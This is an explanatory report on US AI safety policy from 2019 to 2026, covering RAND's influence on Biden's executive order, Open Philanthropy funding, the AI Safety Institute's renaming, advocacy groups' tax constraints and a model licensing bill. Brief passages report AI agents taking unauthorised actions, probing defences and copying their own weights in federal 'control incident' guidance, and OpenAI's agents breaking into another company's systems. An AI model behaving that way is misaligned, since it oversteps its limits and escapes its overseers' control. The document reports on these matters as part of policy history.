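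Matan Chorev, who came from the State Department's policy planning staff, directs the RAND division that covers AI, biological threats and geopolitics. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he compared the division's task to RAND's early work on nuclear weapons, when officials had no strategy for a technology they barely understood. He said that failing to prepare for AI could be catastrophic "not only for U.S. national security, but also for humanity itself". Few people at CSET would have said that in 2019. His example of the division's research was more conventional, a study of which states have the chips, money, talent and energy to build frontier AI.

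### Who paid for the AI work?

Open Philanthropy made at least four gifts to RAND after Matheny took over:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund |
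| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |

Politico reported the first two, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives the date of the third, and Open Philanthropy published the fourth. The four total $28.5 million. Press reports of "more than $15 million" cover the first two, and Cruz's figure of $16 million matches the first and third combined.

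RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from government, so it never depended on Open Philanthropy the way CSET did. But agencies mostly pay for answers to their own questions. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its money, so he could study questions no agency had asked. He put much of the October gift into training people and studying China, although Open Philanthropy categorized the whole gift under potential risks from advanced AI.

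In September 2023 Matheny also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee Anthropic. According to Cruz's letter, he also sat on the board of Horizon, whose fellows RAND hosted. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND had reviewed the Anthropic seat for conflicts, that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee", and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. RAND addressed the concerns about money but said less about the critics' other complaint, that the same few people served as funder, adviser and trustee.

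### The licensing proposal

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, was circulating a detailed plan for Congress to license advanced AI. Under a licensing system, companies need the government's permission to do certain work. Alstott wanted to "constrain the proliferation" of the most advanced systems.

The plan became public through an email that Politico obtained for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott had sent the email on 19 April to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was "not a RAND report". He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had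 wanted to keep the plan private because it wasn't final.

The number is Alstott's own, and a staffer who receives a document may never open it. Still, forty was a lot for that spring, when most people in AI governance had apparently never spoken to a congressional staffer. Policy people often share unfinished drafts, so the secrecy was less sinister than it looks, but it meant that opponents of licensing couldn't answer a proposal they hadn't seen.

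Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, argued that licensing would further entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only the companies rich enough to build them, and so would help smaller competitors. Whether he is right depends on where the government sets the threshold and whether it later moves it. A threshold that only the largest developers reach protects small firms at first, but a growing firm will eventually reach it and face costs that its older rivals have already absorbed. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which critics expected to benefit from licensing, said he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

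RAND's leaders also made the case in public. On 22 June 2023, Matheny testified to the House Science Committee, with a written statement titled *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Politico reported that he recommended licensing to the committee and in the Washington Post, but Congress did not create a licensing system. On 19 September, Alstott told a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

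### Biological attacks and stolen models

RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers played attackers, to test whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. In an interim report in October 2023, RAND warned that the models could help with planning. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

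The result was awkward for RAND, which had just taken $10 million for biosecurity and whose researcher had alarmed Romney. RAND published it anyway, which supports Hiday's claim about independence. The exercise tested planning on paper with 2023 models, so it is poor evidence about laboratory work or what later models can do. The result came out three months after Biden signed the executive order, so officials who read RAND on this subject while drafting the order would have seen only the more worrying interim version.

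The other study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Alstott co-wrote, listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states. The Security Level 5 Taskforce took its name from that scale. The study was probably more useful to a company's security staff than testimony about existential risk, because they could compare their defences with the list.

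### What did Executive Order 14110 require?

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered fraud, discrimination and lost jobs as well as national security. Its strongest provision on catastrophic risk was a reporting duty in section 4.2. That duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

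A company that was training a very powerful model, or intended to, had to tell the government what training it was doing and how it protected that work, who held the model's weights and how it guarded them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach that total. No model known at the time had been trained with that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

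A company can easily count the operations used to train a model, and can estimate them before training starts. But the count only measures computation, and a developer with better methods can build a more dangerous model with fewer operations. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and keep them up to date, and it used a threshold of 10^26 operations until the department did so.

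The duty was far weaker than a licence, because a company had to tell the government about its model but didn't need permission to train or release it. The White House therefore did not adopt the central part of Alstott's April proposal.

### How much of the order came from RAND?

In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for section 4. Cruz repeated this in his letter. He added that Matheny had admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that it contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony.

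RAND's account was more modest. According to Cruz's own summary, its spokesman said RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reproduces a statement in which Hiday also described RAND's role in general terms, as researching critical topics and then sharing the research.

Both accounts could be true. A long draft from outside is only a recommendation until an official accepts it. Nobody seems to have published the drafts, so readers can't compare them with the final text. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than Cruz suggested. Alstott testified six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was presumably well advanced, and he may have recommended things he knew the White House already planned.

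The White House also had people who understood the subject without RAND's help. Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher who later worked at the federal AI Safety Institute, named Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, as one of the order's chief architects. Reich (2025) recounted in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the White House had already negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading companies that summer, including access for testing before release. RAND probably affected the details of the reporting duty more than the decision to issue the order.

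### The House Science Committee's letter

Members of Congress worried about similar influence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the home of the new AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023, a day before Politico's article on RAND appeared online, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director. Three were Democrats and three were Republicans, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They asked how the institute would choose and oversee the outside researchers it funded, Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to research from groups like RAND.

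The members' deeper objection was scientific. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to support the point that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity. The criticism was fair in 2023. Reich, who went to work at the institute, described red teaming as companies making things up and posting the results on their websites.

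The committee members were not trying to close the institute. Two months later, three of the six, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for another $10 million to set it up, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), an announcement from Stevens's office.

### What survived the order's revocation?

In an April 2024 paper on AI and misinformation, which Cruz quoted, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn Biden's executive order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the U.S. Code, he did so in section 2(ggg) of another order, as part of a long list of Biden's actions.

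| Part of the 2023 policy | What it rested on | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | The order | Ended in January 2025 |
| Government tests before release | Agreements with companies | Continued on new terms, with more companies |
| The AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's existing budget | Survived under two new names |

The institute survived although Congress had never authorised or funded it. Reich said the Commerce Department had started it with "couch change". Stanford lent him to the government at no charge, under the kind of arrangement that also lets outside organisations pay for fellows in agencies. The small staff tested whether AI models could help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they could copy themselves.

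Reich thought the companies had good reason to stay, because government testing let them say that they weren't just evaluating themselves and might help with liability if something went wrong. None had withdrawn when he left on 17 January 2025. He also hoped that the institute's narrow focus on national security would appeal to Trump's officials as much as it had to Biden's. He had worked there and wanted it to succeed, but events mostly proved him right.

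In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the new agreements allowed tests in classified settings (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI had also evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found it worse than American models on accuracy, security and cost. Such comparisons inform officials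 about risk and also help American companies sell their products.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified benchmarking process as well as the review before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Skadden, suggests that this process could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Officials learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading the developer's report, so in that respect the process already goes further than Biden's reporting duty, although a company can decline to take part.

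The testers were also poorly equipped to use the access. CAISI's director lasted only days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that by November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump might bring it more money. Congress hadn't passed a law setting the centre's budget and duties.

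Without a law, the executive branch was also free to act harshly. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while the company was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its systems. The Brennan Center notes suspicions that the dispute influenced the restriction, but the administration's allies deny that it did. Published rules that applied to every developer would have made this suspicion easier to check.

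By the autumn the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do about risks from AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

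On 16 October 2026 the renamed centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes a "control incident" from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system. In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agencies advised developers to expect agents to find gaps in their defences, and to watch for agents copying their own weights. A federal document was now describing something close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had feared, and the danger it described did not depend on a foreign enemy.

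## Why did advocacy and lobbying groups open in Washington in 2023?

The new groups opened to ask Congress for specific laws, which CSET and most other think tanks would not do. ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed it had made senators curious about extreme risks, but hardly anyone in the field had a bill to offer. One new group, the Center for AI Policy, wrote a complete bill but ran out of money after two years, which its director blamed on donors who preferred research to advocacy.

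### What a think tank couldn't do

CSET can tell a congressional staffer how a licensing system would work and what it might cost, but it won't ask a member of Congress to sponsor a licensing bill. When Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated his licensing plan in April 2023, he asked readers to keep his name off it, so a legislator who liked the plan would have had nobody to defend it in public.

Legislators also want to know who supports a proposal. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, said in a May 2025 appeal for donations that congressional offices often asked him what some other group thought of his policy. Most offices back a bill only if they think it can pass, and endorsements help them judge whether it will.

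Green-Lowe's best example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million working out how sellers of synthetic DNA should check their customers. Biosecurity was already a priority for the field's donors, yet his group was the only organisation listed as an endorser. He thought Congress took such silence to mean that experts didn't consider the risk important. The law doesn't fully explain the silence, because even a charity may endorse a few bills.

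### How do the tax rules work?

Most think tanks and foundations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity may not support candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Since "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose to follow a formula instead. It caps lobbying at 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

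The Center for AI Policy needed about $1.6 million a year. As a charity using the formula, it could have spent up to about $230,000 a year on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators. But explaining a danger to congressional staffers without taking a position on a bill generally isn't lobbying, so a charity can give such briefings without limit.

A section 501(c)(4) social-welfare organisation can lobby for its cause without limit, and it can back candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. Donations to it aren't tax-deductible, as the Center for AI Policy warned on its donations page.

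Restrictions on grants give private foundations a stronger reason than the tax deduction to prefer charities. A foundation can fund a social-welfare organisation only for work other than lobbying, must check how the organisation spends the money, and pays a tax if it breaks these rules. Many donor-advised funds (accounts from which people recommend gifts to charity) and company matching schemes exclude social-welfare organisations. Lobbying groups therefore depend mostly on individuals willing to give without a tax deduction.

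The Center for AI Policy described its supporters as mainly such individuals, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It withheld their names to protect their privacy. It disclosed that it had received seed money through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and that it refused money from companies building AI software or hardware. Congressional offices knew what the group wanted but not who provided most of its funding. When think tanks had grants from Open Philanthropy, offices tended to know more about who funded them than about what they wanted.

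### What changed in 2023?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. By September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published a one-page framework for licensing advanced AI, and Senator Schumer was holding closed forums on AI.

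The Center for AI Policy launched in June, after the statement and before the framework. Its founders thought very few researchers were taking the warnings to policymakers or turning them into legislation. Green-Lowe later concluded that they were already late. He wrote that the movement wasted its chance that spring because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one.

This may overstate the chance. Green-Lowe himself called the Congress of 2023 and 2024 historically unproductive and blamed that for the failure of bills his group had helped edit. A finished licensing bill would have faced the same obstacle in May 2023, though it might have given Hawley and Blumenthal more to work from than one page.

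### The new groups and the older ones

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, founded the Center for AI Policy with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. The center hired its first professional staff that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had handled product-safety cases, joined to draft legislation and later ran the organisation. By January 2025 he had ten staff, including former aides to a Republican congressman from Florida and a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley.

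The Center for AI Safety, a charity, created a separate Action Fund to lobby. By 2025 the Action Fund focused on chip security. It wanted ways to verify the location of exported chips and more capacity for the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce export controls. A member of Congress could support both without believing that AI might cause extinction.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, set out to cover nearly all of AI policy. It worked on both present harms and catastrophic ones, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. By 2025 it had the largest advocacy team in the field. Green-Lowe thought it was better placed than his own group to promote moderate bills, such as those giving more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

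Two older organisations expanded their work in Washington. One was the Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, has its own social-welfare arm and received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its demands to the Senate on liability were among the strictest. It wanted developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. For somewhat less capable systems, it wanted courts to presume negligence unless the developer could show otherwise.

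Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a campaign by Sneha Revanur, then a teenager, against the use of algorithms in California's bail decisions. This early focus was close to the concerns of AI ethics, which made Encode an unusual partner for groups worried about human extinction. It later co-sponsored SB 1047, California's bill on safety tests for powerful AI models.

| Group | What it mainly asked for | Publicly known money by 2025 |
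|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Permits for the most dangerous models | Individuals and seed money linked to Tallinn; budget of about $1.6 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security and stronger export enforcement | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Bills on present and catastrophic harms | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation |
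| Future of Life Institute | Strict liability and other binding rules | Buterin's gift |
| Encode | State and federal safety laws | Future of Life Institute; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Policy Network | Action on the security risks of AGI | Looking for donors |
| PauseAI US | A treaty banning AGI until it is safe | Looking for donors |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly Tallinn's money. The AI Policy Network started lobbying in early 2024, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, led its work in Congress. All these groups were small compared with the companies. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe, about 15 times what his group needed to operate for a year.

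### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy put its model bill online in March 2024. The web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linked the bill to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The group formally announced the bill on 9 April, and its *Release* (2024) lists provisions for a new agency, hardware monitoring, liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about existential risk, went through the text section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024).

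The new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Initial test | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Fewer than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scored 80% on certain benchmarks |
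| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet rules the agency would write within 30 months |

The line between low and medium concern was a hundred times lower than the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Thirty thousand H100 chips could cross that line in about a day, and Mowshowitz thought it should have been higher. However, medium-concern developers didn't need permission to proceed, though they did have to complete paperwork and testing.

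For a high-concern system, a company would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights and for deployment. Panels of three judges, picked at random from the agency's appointees, would score each application, normally within 60 days. To get a training permit, a company would have to predict the model's capabilities, explain why they would be safe, and plan for the prediction being wrong. To get a deployment permit, it would need evidence that the system reliably did what its designers intended, and a way to monitor it and shut it down. A company that was denied a permit could go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

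The bill turned several of the field's old worries into questions on a form, which almost nobody had done before. But it let the agency set the passing score, so a company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what score it needed. Judges could also consider the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's aims, feared that officials could use this discretion to shut out newcomers or people they disliked.

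Developers would also have owed a duty of care to the public and faced strict liability, with an exception for honest errors. If several companies contributed to a disaster, a victim could have recovered the full damages from any of them. A developer couldn't have defended itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the system's misbehaviour, or that it had released the model openly. Offences such as training a model after the agency had refused a permit would have carried 10 to 25 years in prison. Someone who never applied for a permit would have committed only a misdemeanour, which Mowshowitz noticed could reward people for not applying.

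The proposed law would have let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. During an emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized a model's weights or halted all frontier development. Green-Lowe argued that without such a law, officials would either hesitate in a crisis or overreact, for instance by nationalising every advanced AI company.

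Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before publishing. The objection is serious if courts treat a model's weights as speech, a question they had not settled. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Neil Chilson objected that the bill would cover harmless systems such as weather models. The Center for AI Policy replied in a letter that the bill expressly exempted them. According to Mowshowitz, the bill put weather models on a fast-track list that still required a form of less than two pages, though most would probably have fallen below the computing threshold anyway.

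Open models were a harder problem because a developer can't monitor a model, trace its users or withdraw it once the weights are public. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness against these dangers. Mowshowitz counted eight criteria for deployment and thought an open model would fail five of them. On his reading, the bill would have come close to banning the open release of high-concern models, despite its stated aim of balance.

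No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when it appeared, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The same month, four senators led by Mitt Romney published a two-page framework, which they turned into a bill in December. The bill proposed a safety review office in the Commerce Department and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The Center for AI Policy praised it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Green-Lowe later pointed out that the bill did nothing about AI systems whose own goals conflict with people's.

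In April 2025 the group revised its proposal to appeal to Republicans. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would have the agency base permits on audits by independent private firms. A small government office would check the audits and block a release if it wasn't satisfied. Sellers of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter would report the sales, an idea similar to one in Saif Khan's 2021 paper for CSET. Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause in AI development, because staffers met that idea with blank stares, but he wanted the government to know where the chips were in case it ever decided to order a pause.

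### How the Center for AI Policy lost its funding

In 2024 several donors wrote Green-Lowe six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours hiring each person but only about one hour raising the money for that person's salary. He built a team sized for that level of funding, but in 2025 the group's income fell by more than half. Funders that turned him down or didn't reply included Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. When he published his appeal in May, the group had about $150,000 left, little more than one month's costs.

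The appeal failed. The group stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a free service for reviewing draft legislation and a network of student volunteers. To start again, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

The donors gave Green-Lowe no specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had stopped believing that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that his group wasn't a good use of money. A former colleague who asked around afterwards heard more specific criticisms: that the group lacked technical expertise, had hired too fast and had put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that its early staff had disagreed about strategy. This account deserves some weight because the colleague had originally viewed the group more favourably.

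Commenters on the appeal suggested other reasons. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage linking AI safety groups to their billionaire backers might have frightened donors. Another suspected, but was not confident, that donors who had stakes in AI companies, or whose friends did, avoided groups that wanted to slow those companies down. Tallinn is a counterexample to the second theory, since he invested early in Anthropic and still helped fund the Center for AI Policy.

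### Were there three researchers for every advocate?

Green-Lowe concluded more broadly that donors were paying for far too much research and far too little advocacy. In 2025 he went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States. He counted people with titles such as "researcher" or "policy analyst" as researchers and people in government relations or communications as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

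Green-Lowe didn't publish his list because some organisations preferred not to be known for working on catastrophic risk, so readers can't check how he classified anyone. A separate count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), supports the rough size of his total. It found 500 people in non-technical AI safety work at 49 organisations, about twice his figure for the United States, but doesn't show how many of them were advocates.

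His exclusions affected the ratio in both directions:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 4.8 |
| Assume researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | About 2.8 |
| Assume they spend 30%, at the same effectiveness | About 1.6 |

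Green-Lowe made the 10% adjustment and thought it generous. It probably was for university scholars, but researchers at CSET or RAND testified, briefed officials and chose topics according to what officials asked, even though none had "advocate" in their job titles. The shortage looks real under any of these assumptions, but its severity depends largely on how these researchers spent their time, which LinkedIn doesn't show.

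In 2026 *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cited the figure more loosely, as the ratio for "US AI safety". Green-Lowe had left out everyone working on technical safety, and including them would have made the ratio much higher.

He thought the ratio of researchers to advocates was backwards because advocacy changes the law directly, while research only makes advocates more effective. One surveyor can improve the work of a thousand builders, but it would be foolish for a crew of two to have one of them survey full-time. On this reasoning, a field with fewer than 60 advocates should retrain many of its researchers as advocates, even if that takes months.

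The surveyor analogy fits a paper that compares types of policy without mentioning a bill, and Green-Lowe thought most of the field's research was like that. It fits the chip controls badly, because Khan and Ben Buchanan took their ideas from CSET into government themselves, without a lobbyist. Research can also show that a policy won't work, just as a surveyor can find that the ground won't support a house. If nobody knows which law would help, hiring more people to promote one could make matters worse.

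The main disagreement was over whether anyone did know. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether faster AI progress was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies, but Green-Lowe thought the time for being tentative was over. Green-Lowe estimated that his group's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He argued that if each life is worth $1 million, even a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion.

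On those numbers, the law would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by roughly one in a million a year, so the cost of compliance matters much less than whether the law lowers the risk or raises it. A law that raised the risk by 0.1%, perhaps by driving development into secrecy or locking in the wrong tests, would do as much harm as the good Green-Lowe hoped for. He answered that getting a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model was very unlikely to make things worse. That argument is persuasive for a simple audit requirement, but less so for an agency with discretion over permits, which Congress would find hard to abolish.

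Green-Lowe's former colleague said donors also worried that a weak group would use up the little time staffers had for AI safety, and that clumsy campaigning would make it a partisan cause. The colleague replied that interest could grow with exposure. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had visited one of the group's events and later went to others on AI safety. But Foster is only one congressman, and as a physicist he was easy to interest. On partisanship, a commenter on Green-Lowe's essays recalled climate campaigners who fought carbon-capture projects that would have served their stated goals.

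Before publishing his last essay, Green-Lowe sent it to the five largest institutional donors. Several corrected details, but he said none had changed his main point, which was that the donors judged AI governance grants informally and without written criteria. He had suggested measures they could use, such as how many of a group's edits ended up in bills. His own group had some success by that measure, with three offices accepting its changes, but he couldn't name the offices without breaking Washington's norms, so donors had to take the group's best evidence on trust.

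The colleague also estimated that direct lobbying received between 1% and 15% of spending on AI safety, with a best guess of about $20 million a year out of $800 million. Private grants made the estimate very rough.

### Groups and money in 2026

By 2026 a shortage of groups able to use money was becoming a bigger problem than a shortage of money. Employees of the leading AI companies expected to become rich when their employers went public, and many wanted to spend some of the money on AI policy. Leicht warned in *The Flood* that they would find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington, most with similar tactics. By then Americans for Responsible Innovation had become the leading one, and it had links to Public First, a network that spends money on elections.

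His main example was a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models and to plan against the most severe harms, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override of state laws and ignored the requirements for developers.

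Leicht liked the draft, which he admitted influenced his view. He understood the group's reasons. It had allied itself with unions and child-safety campaigners to protect state laws, and it expected a better offer later. But he complained that no safety group of similar size argued the other side, so a legislator who wanted to trade state laws for federal safety rules had no such group to work with. Hiring more advocates, as Green-Lowe wanted, wouldn't solve this if they all worked for the same coalition.

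The Center for AI Policy had meant to fill one of these gaps. Green-Lowe never expected Congress to pass his bill quickly. He wanted staffers to know it already when a disaster or a frightening near miss made them look for a plan. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, about a year after he had laid off most of the people who were supposed to explain the bill. It was still in circulation that November, when *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed it with drafts from MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI as an ambitious option for Congress after a larger accident.

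## Have briefings moved Congress?

Briefings probably made some members of Congress more ready to act on catastrophic risk, but they don't explain why so many spoke up in September 2026, within days of a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

### How does a briefing work?

A briefing usually starts with an email or phone call to a member's office. In November 2026 ethanelasky advised AI researchers to first contact the members who represent their own district and state, because staffers give priority to constituents, and to check whether those members sit on a relevant committee. Researchers should ask for the staffer who handles technology and bring a memo of half a page to three pages.

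Torres gives an example of such a memo in *AI Safety Briefing*. The memo opens with a "bottom line" of a few sentences, which defines superintelligence, cites the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, and points out that the federal government has no safety requirements for AI development. An accompanying one-page card has a plan for a 30-minute meeting, answers to common objections, and the request to make.

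Congressional staffers want briefers to make specific requests. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes about 50 to 70 meetings that its writer held in May and June 2023. Many staffers asked for draft legislation, but the writer started bringing a printed page of ideas only halfway through. Loss of control came up in these meetings as one of several dangers.

A staffer who likes an idea may write it into a bill or amendment, or rewrite an outsider's draft. A member then has to introduce the bill, and a committee has to hold a markup, where it amends the text and votes on whether to advance it. Members can also attach text to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

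Small phrases in a draft bill can matter a great deal. Some bills would create "independent verification organizations", which the government would license to evaluate AI models. People involved in the drafting told ethanelasky that these evaluators might have to be for-profit, wait before hiring anyone who had left a leading laboratory, and refuse money from funders with ties to one. The last condition could exclude any group with a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), because its funder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that many safety researchers would trust most with the job, might not qualify. The conversations were private, so nobody else can check them, but a researcher could explain this kind of problem to a staffer in one meeting.

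It is hard to tell whether a meeting has worked. The writer from 2023 thought the main effect was to move AI up the staffers' lists of priorities, which might have a hundred items. A commenter who had worked in Washington replied that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen.

### ControlAI's results in Britain and America

ControlAI, which campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, has published more about its briefings than most groups, but its detailed accounts are about the British Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), the group's policy adviser describes how she wrote to parliamentarians she didn't know, kept writing if they didn't answer, and offered them 45-minute meetings. Around 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

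She began by handing each parliamentarian the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it, because she had no authority to claim that AI could cause extinction. Then she explained why the signatories were worried, asked the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's own statement, and asked who else might want a meeting. One in three signed, although staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". Many people in Washington had assumed the same before 2023.

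In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez continues the account to February 2026. She found the first ten supporters the hardest to get. Once she had 40 or 50, they began introducing her to colleagues. She learned to bring up practical steps earlier after one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

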